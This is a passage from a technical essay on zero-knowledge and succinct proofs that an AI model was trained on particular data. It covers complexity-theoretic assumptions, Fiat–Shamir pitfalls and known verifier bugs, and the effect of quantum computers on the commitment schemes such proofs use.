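The first premise has much better support. A developer willing to reveal the data needs no assumption, because it can hand over the witness. A few special problems have zero-knowledge proofs that need no assumption. Goldreich and colleagues give one for showing that two graphs are isomorphic, meaning they are identical except for the names of their vertices. Zero-knowledge proofs without assumptions are unlikely to exist for every NP statement.

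Ostrovsky and Wigderson (1993), in *Nontrivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions*, explained why. Their argument is easiest to follow when the prover sends a single message and both sides can read a public random string. Zero knowledge guarantees a simulator, which produces a realistic string and proof without the witness. If one-way functions did not exist, anyone could run an efficient program backwards, from its output to random choices that would have produced it. That would give a way to test a statement without a witness:

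1. Generate a genuine public string.
2. Run the simulator backwards to find random choices with which it would have produced this string.
3. Run the simulator forwards with those choices, and let the verifier's program check the proof that comes out.

If the statement is false, the check fails almost every time, because the string is genuine and the proof system is sound. If the statement is true, the check almost always succeeds, because the simulated proof resembles a real one. The procedure would therefore quickly decide whether any statement the proof system covers is true. If some of these statements are hard to decide, one-way functions must exist.

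For problems that are hard only in the worst case, Ostrovsky and Wigderson obtained a weaker kind of one-way function, for which different inputs may defeat different attackers. Hirahara and Nanashima removed this limitation for NP as a whole in *One-Way Functions and Zero Knowledge* (2024), proving that one-way functions exist exactly when NP is hard in the worst case and every NP problem has a zero-knowledge proof.

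An auditor cannot avoid the assumption by tolerating larger errors. In *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions*, Chakraborty, Hulett and colleagues (2026) studied systems with large errors. They add up the probability of rejecting an honest prover, the probability of accepting a false statement, and the zero-knowledge error, which measures how well an efficient test can distinguish simulated conversations from real ones. If these errors sum to 1, a trivial system can achieve them by choosing at random between always rejecting, always accepting and having the prover reveal the witness.

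The older test can fail even when the soundness and zero-knowledge errors add up to less than 1. Chakraborty and colleagues constructed an artificial protocol with a soundness error of 0.25 and a zero-knowledge error of 0.5. For this protocol, the test accepts true and false statements equally often. They proved by another method that one-way functions are still necessary, assuming that NP is hard in the worst case. Their main theorem covers arguments with a fixed number of rounds in which the verifier's messages are random numbers. So even an auditor who tolerated being fooled one time in four would depend on one-way functions.

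### Why short proofs are only arguments

Brevity has a price of its own. The colouring protocol is sound against a prover with unlimited computing power, but Kilian's is not, because such a prover could find hash collisions. Goldreich and Håstad showed that this is probably unavoidable. Suppose a problem has an interactive proof, sound against every prover, in which the two sides exchange at most $c$ bits on a statement of length $n$. Then a randomised program can solve the problem without a witness in time

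$$2^{O(c)} \cdot \mathrm{poly}(n)$$

With only $c$ bits, there are at most about $2^c$ possible conversations. The program goes through them all and uses random sampling to estimate how often the verifier would accept, which gives an estimate of the best possible prover's chance of success. Since the proof is sound against every prover, the best one succeeds with high probability only if the statement is true. The same program would not work for an argument, because the best possible prover could break the assumption and succeed with false statements too.

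If every NP statement had a proof as short as Kilian's arguments, every NP problem could be solved in only slightly more than polynomial time, which most complexity theorists do not believe.

*On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover* (Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson, 2002) gives strong evidence that it does not help to let the auditor send long messages and restrict only the developer's. If a prover could convince a verifier of any NP statement by sending a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the statement's length, the complement of every NP problem would have an interactive proof with a fixed number of rounds. A statement such as "this formula has no solution" would then have a quick proof, contrary to another standard belief in complexity theory. Kaizen's proof stays the same size however long the training run was, so it is almost certainly only an argument.

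### What the choice of assumption changes

The conclusion would not follow even if both premises were true, because the discrete-logarithm problem alone could be enough. If it is hard, raising $g$ to a power is a one-way function, and the colouring protocol covers every NP statement about every training run. Adding the other 114 problems in the catalogue would not make any more NP statements provable.

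The choice of assumption affects how short a proof can be and against whom it protects. If the colouring protocol uses commitments that can be opened in only one way, even a developer with unlimited computing power cannot cheat, but an auditor with the same power could work out what the commitments contain and read the training data. In 1988, Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau described the opposite arrangement, with arguments that hide the witness perfectly but are sound only against provers with limited computing power. They assumed that factoring is hard. Nguyen, Ong and Vadhan later achieved almost perfect hiding from any one-way function.

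A hospital that trains a model on medical records might prefer the second arrangement. If someone breaks the assumption in thirty years, the records stay secret, and a forged proof would come too late to affect a finished audit. A regulator who expects disputes about old models might prefer the first.

Some mathematical claims about training do not appear to be NP statements. For example, "No choice of random seed would have produced a model that fails this test" has no obvious witness that covers all seeds at once. Such claims may still be provable, because interactive proofs cover every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. In 1988, Ben-Or and colleagues showed how to make these proofs zero-knowledge using one-way functions. The obstacle is the prover's work, since the general method could require the developer to go through every possible seed.

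### If public-key cryptography failed

In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, depending on which problems are hard, and nobody has proved which one we live in.

| World | What is true there | One-way functions | Public-key encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | NP problems are easy | No | No |
| Heuristica | NP problems have hard instances, but they are rare | No | No |
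| Pessiland | Typical instances are hard, but nobody can generate hard puzzles along with their solutions | No | No |
| Minicrypt | People can generate such puzzles, but strangers cannot agree on a secret over a public channel | Yes | No |
| Cryptomania | Strangers can agree on a secret over a public channel | Yes | Yes |

The first three worlds have no one-way functions. A secure commitment scheme would provide one, so every commitment scheme in those worlds either reveals its contents or lets the developer change them. Proofs of training that keep the data secret would therefore be impossible.

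Minicrypt is a hypothetical world where one-way functions exist but public-key encryption is impossible. Barak imagines a history that might have led people to believe they lived there. In December 1977, a fictional mathematician named Dieter Chor finds fast algorithms for factoring and discrete logarithms, and researchers conclude that public-key encryption is impossible. A developer in Minicrypt could still commit to its licensed documents, sign the commitment and prove in zero knowledge that the model came from them, because one-way functions are enough for all three steps. If collision-resistant hash functions also existed, Kilian's short arguments would work too. But the developer could not exchange encrypted messages with an auditor it had never met, so the auditor would have to deliver a secret key by courier or in person before sending confidential test texts.

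A fast algorithm for every problem in the catalogue would break the hash-based systems too. Entry 110 is the problem of solving systems of quadratic equations, and a method that solved every such system quickly would prove that P = NP, the scenario known as Algorithmica.

Extremely short zero-knowledge arguments are impossible in Minicrypt. Hirahara and Nanashima, building on earlier work, showed that such arguments for all of NP would give public-key encryption, provided NP is hard in the worst case. Their result applies when the prover sends well under log n bits, where n is the length of the statement. For a statement of a trillion bits, log n is about 40, far less than the roughly 72,000 bits in ZKAudit's 9 kB proof for a single training step.

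## Proofs that anyone can check without talking to the prover

In the colouring protocol and in Kilian's, an auditor asks random questions and the developer answers them. That works for a single audit. But a developer may have to convince regulators in several countries, a foreign government that trusts none of those regulators, and members of the public, some of them years after the training run. With an interactive proof, each would need a separate session, and the developer would have to keep its data ready for all of them. Sessions can also take a long time, 100 hours in the case of Confidential-DPproof.

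A recording of a session between a developer and an auditor convinces only someone who knows that the auditor's questions were random. Suppose the developer has no valid colouring of its map but knows in advance which border the auditor will name. It can give the two countries on that border different colours, colour the others at random, and pass. An auditor colluding with the developer could supply the questions beforehand, and the recording would look exactly like a genuine one. Zero knowledge makes this unavoidable, because it requires a simulator, a program that produces such recordings.

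A non-interactive proof is a file that the developer publishes once and anyone can check.

### Replacing the auditor with a hash function

In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed letting a hash function choose the questions. Their transformation applies to any protocol in which the auditor sends only random numbers, such as the sumcheck. In the earlier example, the inputs $(1, 2, 3, 4)$ and the weights $(2, 1, 3, 2)$ gave the sum 21, and the auditor picked the random numbers 5 and 3. The non-interactive version works as follows:

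1. The developer writes down the public statement, which includes the commitments to both tables and the claimed sum. It adds its first polynomial, $g_1(t) = 4 + 9t + 4t^2$, and hashes everything. Say the result, modulo 97, is 5.
2. The developer uses 5 as the auditor's first number. It adds its second polynomial, $g_2(t) = 77 - 4t - t^2$, to the record and hashes the whole record again. Say the result is 3.
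3. It opens both commitments at the point $(5, 3)$ and publishes the polynomials and the openings.
4. Anyone can recompute the two hashes, get 5 and 3, and make the same checks as a live auditor.

Cryptographers call the growing record the transcript and call the numbers computed from it challenges. The developer must choose $g_1$ before it can learn the first challenge, because changing $g_1$ produces an unrelated hash value.

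With this kind of proof, a dishonest developer can privately make as many attempts as it likes, which it can't do in a live audit. An error probability of $2^{-40}$ is low enough for a live audit, but a computer that tries a billion transcripts a second would succeed in about 18 minutes on average. Designers therefore aim for error probabilities closer to $2^{-128}$.

Some protocols lose nearly all their security when a hash function replaces the verifier's random choices. In the colouring protocol, a cheating developer is likely to survive any single round. If a hash function chose the border in each round separately, the developer could repeat any round it failed until it passed. To prevent this, the developer must commit to all the shuffled maps at once, and one hash value then chooses all the borders. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*,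 point out that protocols with many rounds need a stronger property called round-by-round soundness, which means that a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of rescuing a false claim in any round. The sumcheck has this property if the prime is large.

### The random-oracle model

The usual security proof for Fiat–Shamir treats the hash function as a random oracle (entry 8 in the catalogue), a black box that everyone shares and that answers each new input at random. A developer can learn a challenge only by submitting the transcript to the oracle, and each new transcript gives an independent chance of a favorable challenge. Pointcheval and Stern proved in 1996 that Fiat–Shamir is sound in this model.

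No real hash function is a random oracle. A random function that maps 512-bit inputs to 256-bit outputs would need a table with $2^{512}$ entries, while SHA-256 is a short program that anyone can read, run and build into other programs. Benger and colleagues nevertheless list the random oracle among the basic primitives and give MD5 and SHA as examples of functions it idealises, although researchers had already published MD5 collisions in 2004.

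Designers therefore also assume that no attacker can exploit the difference between the oracle and the function they use in its place. According to Arnon and Yogev, nearly all SNARK-based systems depend on this assumption.

Silvio Micali used the same idea in 1994 to make Kilian's protocol non-interactive. The developer hashes the Merkle root to determine which positions to open, then publishes the root and the openings. The hash function, which the auditor chooses and sends as the first message in Kilian's protocol, becomes a public parameter. This was the first succinct non-interactive argument, or SNARG, for every NP statement. A SNARG guarantees that the statement is true, and a SNARK also guarantees that the developer has a witness.

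### Protocols that fail with every real hash function

In 2003 Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Tauman Kalai constructed a protocol that is sound with a live auditor but unsound after the Fiat–Shamir transformation, whichever hash function the designer chooses. They built in a loophole that helps only a prover who can describe the auditor's next random number in advance. Nobody can do that with a live auditor, but after the transformation a public hash function computes the number, so the prover can describe it by giving the function's code and input.

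In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov found a similar failure in a standard protocol, after two decades in which such examples could be dismissed as artificial. The protocol, GKR, checks a computation layer by layer with sumchecks, much as proofs about neural networks do. They showed how to construct, for any hash function, a program that includes the hash function in its own calculations and for which a dishonest prover can "prove" a false output.

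They also showed that a dishonest prover can rewrite any program so that it gives the same results but admits false proofs. An auditor could therefore test a training program, find that it trains models correctly, and still accept a false proof about it. The attack requires the prover to influence how the program is written, so it matters who supplies the equations for a training run.

Experts disagree about how worrying this is. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls the examples "still highly contrived" and expects no practical attacks, but accepts that general security proofs for Fiat–Shamir are now impossible. Cryptography Engineering's *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) warns that idealised models can create confidence in schemes that are completely insecure in practice. Arnon and Yogev find the result "particularly alarming" because blockchain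 networks already use related systems. The danger is greatest for general-purpose systems that accept programs from strangers, but a proof of training usually concerns one program, which the auditor can inspect or write.

One possible repair is to ban programs that can compute the hash function. Arnon and Yogev consider this impractical because hash functions are simple and fast by design, and proof systems must handle large computations. A single training step requires far more arithmetic than computing a hash.

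Their own proposal adds a puzzle that takes more work to solve than the program under examination can do. The prover hashes the transcript to get the puzzle, solves it, and then hashes the transcript together with the solution to get the challenge. The program therefore cannot compute its own challenge. Checking a solution is quick. For a training run, the puzzle would have to take more work than the training, but this adds little to a proof that already takes about a thousand times as long as the training.

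Arnon and Yogev proved their version of Fiat–Shamir secure in a model where the program may also query the random oracle. Ordinary Fiat–Shamir fails in that model. Their proof covers only three-message protocols, and it does not rule out attacks that exploit how a particular hash function works.

### The same mistake in six systems

Implementation errors have caused more immediate trouble. In March 2026, *Unfaithful Claims*, a report by the security company OtterSec, disclosed the same kind of mistake in six general-purpose systems for proving that a program ran correctly: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64.

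In each system, the software computed the challenges from a transcript that left out some values the verifier used later. A dishonest prover could therefore compute the challenges first and then adjust its claim to fit them. OtterSec showed that an attacker could "prove" impossible statements, such as a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, without breaking the hard problems or the hash functions.

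All six teams have fixed the error, usually by changing one or two lines of code. Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M and Binius64 fixed it within a week of hearing about it. Expander fixed it in January 2026, after a report in November, and Ceno fixed it on 5 March, two days after OtterSec published its findings.

The mistake was not new. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* recalls that the security company Trail of Bits described it in 2022 under the name "Frozen Heart", and that the blockchain Solana patched two cases in 2025. OtterSec gives several reasons why it keeps coming back:

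- Academic papers usually describe the interactive protocol, in which the order of the messages takes care of the problem, and leave the programmer to decide what to hash.
- Different teams write different parts of a system, and each may expect another to add a value to the transcript.
- Hashing takes time, so programmers are tempted to leave out values that seem harmless.
- Ordinary tests run an honest prover, which never exploits the gap.

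One safeguard is software that automatically adds everything the prover sends to the transcript. Binius64 already largely worked this way, but its programmers had overlooked the public inputs, which reach the verifier separately. In a proof of training, these would include the settings, any claimed score, and the commitments to the data and the model. A common specification could also help. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù, 2026), a draft for the internet standards community, sets out how to turn a prover's messages into hash inputs and the hash outputs into challenges.

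### What standard assumptions cannot prove

Even a carefully programmed proof system still relies on an idealised hash function. Cryptographers would prefer a reduction showing that anyone who can forge a proof can also solve a well-studied problem, such as factoring large numbers. *Separating Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments From All Falsifiable Assumptions* (Gentry and Wichs, 2010) proved that the usual kind of reduction cannot show this for a system of short proofs that covers every NP statement.

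Their theorem allows a common reference string, which consists of public parameters that someone generates honestly in advance. Such parameters are necessary, because without them at least one false statement would have a fixed short proof that the verifier accepts, and an attacker's program could simply contain it. The theorem can be stated as follows:

If NP contains hard enough problems, no black-box reduction to a falsifiable assumption can prove that a succinct non-interactive argument for all of NP is adaptively sound, unless the assumption is false.

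An assumption is falsifiable here if it can be written as a game between an attacker and an efficient referee who can tell whether the attacker has won. This definition is looser than Naor's grades, and almost every problem in the catalogue meets it. A reduction is black-box if it uses the attacker's program only by giving it inputs and reading its outputs. Soundness is adaptive if it holds even when the attacker chooses the false statement after seeing the public parameters. A proof of training needs adaptive soundness because a developer normally commits to its data and model after the parameters are public.

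"Hard enough" means that even attackers with nearly exponential running time cannot distinguish true statements from false ones. Alagic, Dachman-Soled and colleagues, in *Quantum Black-Box Separations*, and *Separating Non-Interactive Classical Verification of Quantum Computation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) both outline the proof:

1. Imagine an attacker with unlimited computing power that produces false statements with short proofs that the verifier accepts.
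2. The attacker can choose them so that no efficient program can distinguish them from true statements with honest proofs. This is possible because the proofs are short. If a proof helped a program recognise false statements, the program could manage without it by searching through all the possible short proofs.
3. A black-box reduction that has access to this attacker must break the assumption.
4. Now replace the attacker with an efficient program that generates true statements together with their witnesses and proves them honestly. The reduction cannot notice the difference, so it still breaks the assumption.
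5. The reduction and the honest program together form an efficient attack on the assumption, although nobody has forged anything. The assumption was therefore false all along.

A system covered by the theorem may still be secure. Micali's proofs, for example, may be sound with SHA-256, but no black-box reduction can prove this from the hardness of factoring or any other falsifiable assumption. Gentry and Wichs extended the result to proofs that only one chosen verifier can check, and to proofs only slightly shorter than the statement and witness. Alagic and colleagues extended it to reductions that run on a quantum computer.

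Since 2024 several researchers have come close to overcoming the barrier. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two equal-sized programs that do the same thing. Alagic and colleagues explain that these constructions are sound against attackers who choose the false statement late, if the attackers first declare its maximum length. The security proofs use reductions that take time exponential in the length of the witness, which in a proof of training contains the entire dataset. Obfuscation is also far too slow for practical use, even on small programs.

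### Idealised models and knowledge assumptions

Practical systems avoid the barrier in one of two ways. The first is to prove security in an idealised model, such as the random-oracle model or the algebraic group model. In these models the attacker must reveal part of its work, either the inputs it sends to the oracle or how it formed each group element.

The second is to assume directly that an attacker who produces certain values must know something. The standard example is KEA1 (entry 109), which says that anyone who turns $g$ and $g^a$ into a pair $(C, C^a)$ must know the exponent that gives $C$. In the small group from earlier, take $g = 2$ and $a = 3$, so that $g^a = 8$. A prover who picks the exponent 4 can compute

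$$C = 2^4 = 16, \qquad Y = 8^4 \equiv 2 \pmod{23}$$

This is a correct pair, because $16^3 \equiv 2$ as well. The prover needed to know the exponent 4, but not that $a = 3$. KEA1 extends this observation to every possible program working in a large group.

SNARKs use a version with many powers. The public parameters contain $g^{s^i}$ and $g^{a s^i}$ for a secret $s$ and each $i$ up to some limit. A developer who outputs $C = g^{f(s)}$ together with $C^a$ must then, by assumption, know the coefficients of the polynomial $f$, which encode the witness. The verifier can check the pair with a pairing:

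$$e(C,\ g^a) = e(C^a,\ g)$$

If the extracted coefficients form a valid witness, the statement is true. If they do not, a further argument turns the forged proof into a solution to a more conventional problem about discrete logarithms.

The theorem by Gentry and Wichs does not apply to this approach because no efficient referee can decide whether a knowledge assumption has failed. Such assumptions can still be false. In 2004, Mihir Bellare and Adriana Palacio proved that KEA2, a close relative of KEA1, is false if discrete logarithms are hard to compute (cited in entry 109). Its designers had overlooked one way of forming the required values. Later researchers found that the strongest form of knowledge assumptions, which lets the attacker start with arbitrary extra information, fails if indistinguishability obfuscation exists.

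SNARKs seem to require some assumption of this type. *The Hunting of the SNARK* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) constructs them from extractable collision-resistant hash functions, for which anyone who produces a valid hash value must know an input that hashes to it. The paper also proves that the existence of SNARKs essentially implies that such functions exist.

### Training on public data

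Standard assumptions are enough when there is no secret witness. If a developer trains on a public dataset with a public seed, it claims that a given program, run on a given input, produces a model with a given hash. In 2021 Arka Rai Choudhuri, Abhishek Jain and Zhengzhong Jin constructed SNARGs for all such deterministic computations. They assumed only that learning with errors (LWE, entry 100) is hard. LWE is the problem of recovering secret numbers from many linear equations whose results are slightly off.

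The prover uses Merkle trees to commit to the computer's memory before and after every step. One step reads and writes only a few memory cells, so the claim that the step was correct is a small statement about the Merkle roots before and after it. A batch argument then proves all these statements together, with a proof that barely grows as the number of steps increases.

The construction still uses Fiat–Shamir, but with a special hash function instead of a random oracle. In this protocol, only a few challenges would let a false claim through, and these can be computed. Assuming LWE is hard, there are hash functions for which nobody can find a transcript that hashes to one of these challenges. Arnon and Yogev note that such functions are often too inefficient for practical systems.

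The Gentry–Wichs barrier does not apply because anyone can check the claim by rerunning the program. For a computation with $2^{60}$ steps, that is much less work than searching through every possible proof of a few thousand bits, so the second step of their argument fails. *Unambiguous SNARGs for P from LWE with Applications to PPAD Hardness* (Chen, Freitag and colleagues, 2025) constructs arguments from LWE that the prover can extend as the computation continues, and for which nobody can efficiently find two different accepted proofs of the same statement.

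### Training on private data

Private data brings back the harder case. The auditor has only a hash of the dataset, and the claim becomes "some dataset matches this hash, and training on it gives a model that matches that hash". There are $2^{8 \times 10^{12}}$ possible datasets of one terabyte. If the hash values are 256 bits long and spread evenly, about

$$2^{8 \times 10^{12} - 512}$$

of these datasets satisfy both conditions. The claim is almost certainly true whatever the developer did, so the proof needs knowledge soundness.

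*Impossibilities in succinct arguments* (Campanelli, Ganesh and colleagues, 2022) shows further barriers to proving this. In the standard model, where there is no random oracle, SNARKs for all of NP cannot have a single extractor that works for every prover without examining the prover's program. A short proof doesn't contain enough information to recover a terabyte of data. In the random-oracle model, the extractor can also read everything the prover sends to the oracle. With Micali's proofs, this includes all the values from which the prover built its Merkle tree, so the extractor can reconstruct the witness. A knowledge assumption achieves something similar by providing a separate extractor for each program. The paper also proves that the Gentry–Wichs barrier remains when someone prepares public parameters for a specific program in advance.

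Researchers are still trying to build SNARGs for all of NP from more conventional assumptions. *SNARGs for NP from Unprovability of Mathematical Theorems* (Hsieh, Jain and colleagues, 2026) constructs one from LWE, a Diffie–Hellman assumption for groups with pairings, and two assumptions from complexity theory. The newest of these is that a certain weak system of arithmetic cannot prove correct any method for certifying that some true formulas have no short proofs. *SNARGs for NP and Non-Signaling PCPs, Revisited* (Devadas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) proposes another candidate. A talk with a similar title, *On SNARGs for NP and Nullstellensatz Proofs* (2026), describes a candidate whose soundness follows from LWE and a conjecture about polynomials.

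All these constructions are secure only if the attacker chooses the false statement before seeing the public parameters. They also guarantee only that the statement is true, so they would not be enough for a hidden dataset. Even this weaker goal faces obstacles. Chen and Jin (2026), in *On the Impossibility of SNARGs with Short CRS*, found that, under additional assumptions, a broad class of reductions to falsifiable problems cannot work if the public parameters are much shorter than the witness. They ruled out an even broader class for arguments that the prover can extend step by step, as in Kaizen. A developer's witness includes its dataset and every intermediate value, so parameters long enough to avoid these results could run to many terabytes.

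The list of standard assumptions therefore does impose a limit, though a narrower one than the previous section suggested. A regulator who takes part in Kilian's protocol needs to assume only collision-resistant hashing (entry 9) to check any NP claim about private training data. A developer can also use standard assumptions such as LWE to publish a non-interactive proof that anyone can check, if the proof can be at least as long as the data. But if the proof must be short, checkable by anyone, and convincing evidence that the developer has the data, no known security proof relies on the catalogue's standard problems alone. Designers have to add a random oracle, another idealised model or a knowledge assumption.

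## What a quantum computer would break

Every security level given so far assumes an attacker with an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could quickly factor large numbers and compute discrete logarithms, but nobody has published a fast quantum method for finding hash collisions or short vectors in lattices. Four of the five proof-of-training systems whose commitments are clear depend on discrete logarithms being hard to compute.

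### How Shor's algorithm works

Peter Shor published the algorithm behind this threat in 1994. It uses a quantum computer to quickly find a function's period, the distance after which the function repeats. An ordinary computer then uses the period to calculate a factor or a logarithm.

Suppose an attacker wants to factor 21. The powers of 2, divided by 21, leave the remainders 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and 1, and then the sequence starts again, so the period is 6. This means that 21 divides

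$$2^6 - 1 = (2^3 - 1)(2^3 + 1) = 7 \cdot 9$$

The greatest common divisor of 7 and 21 is 7, and that of 9 and 21 is 3, which gives both factors. If the period is odd, or one of the brackets is a multiple of the number, the attacker tries another base. For a number with two large prime factors, a random base works at least half the time.

The difficult part is finding the period. For the numbers used in encryption it can have hundreds of digits, so listing the powers is hopeless. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, and a register of nine qubits can hold a superposition of all the numbers from 0 to 511. Each number has an amplitude, whose squared size gives the probability that a measurement returns that number. For 21, the algorithm runs as follows:

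1. The computer puts the register into an equal superposition of all values of $k$ from 0 to 511 and computes $2^k$ modulo 21 in a second register.
2. It measures the second register. If the result is 8, the first register now contains only $k = 3, 9, 15, \dots$, which are 6 apart. Measuring it at this point would give one of these numbers at random and reveal nothing about the spacing.
3. It applies the quantum Fourier transform to the first register. The amplitudes now reinforce each other near multiples of $512/6 \approx 85.3$ and almost cancel out elsewhere.
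4. It measures the first register. If the result is 427, an ordinary computer notices that $427/512$ is very close to $5/6$ and tries 6 as the period. If the result is 171, the fraction is close to $1/3$. The candidate 3 then fails, because $2^3$ does not leave remainder 1, and the attacker runs the algorithm again.

Measuring a quantum computer's output returns only one number, so Shor's algorithm can't simply try all the answers at once and read off the right one, as popular accounts often suggest. It succeeds because the period leaves a regular pattern that the Fourier transform can detect. A good hash function has no such pattern, so the algorithm doesn't help to break it.

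To find a discrete logarithm, Shor's algorithm looks for a period in the two variables $m$ and $r$ of the function $g^m h^r$, which is also the formula for a Pedersen commitment. In the group modulo 23 with $g = 2$ and $h = 8$, the message 4 with the random number 5 gave the commitment 3, and so did the message 7 with the random number 4. The message 10 with the random number 3 also gives 3. Raising the message by 3 and lowering the random number by 1 leaves the commitment unchanged, so $h = g^3$. Shor's algorithm can find the same kind of repetition in a group with $2^{255}$ elements.

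Larger groups would not help much, because the number of steps in the quantum attack grows roughly with the cube of the length of the numbers. Doubling the length multiplies the quantum attack's steps by about eight, whereas it squares the number of steps for the best general methods on ordinary computers.

### Which entries in the catalogue fall

The catalogue by Benger and colleagues lists 115 hard problems, 80 of them in the discrete logarithm, factoring, product group and pairing families. A quantum computer would solve 70 of these 80, counting a few that the catalogue's reductions cover only for certain parameters. The 70 include all 16 problems about product groups and pairings, because an attacker who can compute the hidden exponents can calculate or check the answer directly. The reductions leave out seven discrete-logarithm problems and three factoring problems, so they do not establish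 that a quantum computer would solve those ten.

A quantum computer would very probably break the other ten too. Shor's algorithm computes discrete logarithms in any finite group whose elements a computer can multiply and write in a standard form. This includes the more unusual groups in the catalogue, such as class groups (entry 46) and the groups used by the XTR system (entry 43). Some problems need more than one run. In the double discrete-logarithm problem (entry 36), the attacker must find $x$ from $g^{(a^x)}$. The first run gives $a^x$, and a second run uses that to find $x$.

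| Family | Hard problems | Effect of Shor's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithms | 35 | Solves at least 28, probably all |
| Factoring | 29 | Solves at least 26, probably all |
| Product groups | 7 | Solves all |
| Pairings | 9 | Solves all |
| Lattices | 15 | No efficient attack known |
| Miscellaneous | 20 | Solves at least 2 |

The two miscellaneous problems are entries 127 and 128, which concern groups with two independent generators. Shor's algorithm can find both exponents. The total is therefore at least 72 of the 115 problems, and probably 82.

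It is less clear whether a quantum computer would break the multiplicative knapsack (entry 122). The attacker knows a product and must work out which numbers from a list were multiplied to get it. A quantum computer could use discrete logarithms to turn the product into a sum, but finding which numbers make up a given sum can also be hard.

If discrete logarithms were easy, entry 109, the knowledge-of-exponent assumption, would be trivially true, because the extractor it requires could compute the exponent from $C$. But the assumption would no longer help prove SNARKs secure, because those proofs also need some discrete-logarithm problem to be hard.

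No published quantum algorithm efficiently solves the lattice problems, the problem about error-correcting codes (entry 111) or general systems of quadratic equations (entry 110). This does not prove these problems are hard, and resistance to Shor's algorithm does not make a scheme secure. The basic version of entry 120, for example, had already been broken using ordinary computers.

The first 13 primitives in the catalogue are not tied to particular problems. Raising $g$ to a power would stop being a one-way function, but other one-way functions would probably remain.

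### What happens to proofs of training

A large enough quantum computer would make the Hyrax commitments in *zkDL*, VeriLoRA and *zkLLMPoT* no longer binding. A developer with such a computer could then forge a proof that it had trained a model only on licensed documents.

ZKAudit's KZG commitments would fail too, because a quantum computer could calculate the trusted setup's secret from the public parameters, even if every participant had been honest.

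An attacker could use one run of Shor's algorithm against many models, because developers can share the same public parameters. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* describes a similar weakness in Zcash, a cryptocurrency that uses zero-knowledge proofs for private payments. Computing one discrete logarithm on the right elliptic curve would be enough to attack a whole family of its payment pools.

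The hash-based system by Garg and colleagues does not have this weakness. Whether Kaizen has it depends on its commitment scheme. If the scheme relied on discrete logarithms, Kaizen's recursion would not help, because proving that an earlier proof was checked means little if the developer could have forged that proof.

Replacing the vulnerable part is easier in some systems than in others. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* draws on a mid-2026 analysis by the cryptologist Andreas Renz, who distinguishes designs in which the commitment scheme is a separate component, as KZG often is, from designs that build the vulnerable assumption into the verifier's equations. Inner-product arguments are of the second kind, because the check itself repeatedly combines group elements. *zkLLMPoT* uses such an argument to open its commitments, but its sumchecks and lookups do not depend on it.

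### Why the training data can stay secret

The data can stay hidden even if a quantum computer breaks soundness. Pedersen commitments are perfectly hiding, so an attacker who computed every discrete logarithm involved would still have only one equation with two unknowns, the message and the random number. However much computing power the attacker had, every message would remain as likely as it was before they saw the commitment.

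Encryption offers no such protection. The NSA, the US agency responsible for protecting classified systems, warned on 2 December 2026 that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they have the means. An RSA ciphertext and its public key together determine the message, so anyone who can factor the key can read it. A hospital could publish a proof based on perfectly hiding commitments without fearing that a quantum computer would later extract patients' records from it. But if it also sent those records to an auditor over a connection protected only by RSA or elliptic curves, an eavesdropper could store the traffic and read it decades later.

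To keep the data hidden from a quantum computer, the developer must use fresh random numbers throughout, as *zkLLMPoT* does. A plain KZG commitment contains no randomness, so anyone can test a guess about the data, even without a quantum computer. The rest of the proof must also hide the data without relying on discrete logarithms.

### Old proofs, new proofs and old commitments

Suppose a developer published a proof in 2026 and quantum computers first become able to compute the necessary logarithms in 2040. If a reliable record shows that the proof existed in 2026, it is still good evidence in 2040, because nobody could have forged it in 2026. A file that first appears in 2040 and merely carries the date 2026 is worthless as evidence, because someone could have just forged it.

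Renz calls the threat "collect now, forge later" and separates two consequences. An attacker can create false proofs for as long as anyone's software accepts the old format, and old proofs lose their value as evidence if nobody can tell them from later forgeries. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* argues that trusted dates largely solve the second problem for blockchains, which record the order in which they accepted proofs, but that certificates kept without such a record are at greater risk.

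The record of when a proof was made must also withstand a quantum computer. A timestamp signed with RSA or an elliptic-curve key would not be enough, because an attacker with a quantum computer could forge both the signature and the proof. Printing a hash of the proof in a newspaper would work, as long as nobody can find another file with the same hash.

A proof dated before quantum computers could break it remains convincing, but the date does not keep the commitments inside it binding. If a court in 2040 orders the developer to open a Pedersen commitment from 2026, a developer with a quantum computer could open it to a different dataset. The old proof would still show that the developer had a suitable dataset in 2026, but not that the files presented in court are that dataset. A new proof about the old commitment would have the same defect, even if its proof system were secure against quantum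 computers.

Zcash's designers ran into this problem. According to one of their specifications, an attacker could still spend money that never existed even if Zcash switched to a quantum-safe proof system and rebuilt the table of payments with a suitable hash function, because the commitments to individual payments would not be binding. On 28 July 2026 Zcash opened a new payment pool, Ironwood, with a payment format that could let owners recover their funds after such a break, but the recovery procedure is still unfinished.

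ZKAudit's hash-based commitments to the data and weights avoid this problem, so a developer could still produce new proofs about them with a different proof system.

### How large a quantum computer the attack needs

Physical qubits are prone to errors, so engineers combine many of them into one more reliable logical qubit. Estimates of the resources an attack needs give the number of logical qubits, which determines the size of the machine, and the number of Toffoli gates, a type of operation that takes up much of the running time.

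In March 2026 Ryan Babbush and colleagues at Google Quantum AI, UC Berkeley, the Ethereum Foundation and Stanford estimated the cost of computing a discrete logarithm on secp256k1, the elliptic curve that Bitcoin uses for signatures. As *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* reports, they gave two options:

- fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates
- fewer than 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates

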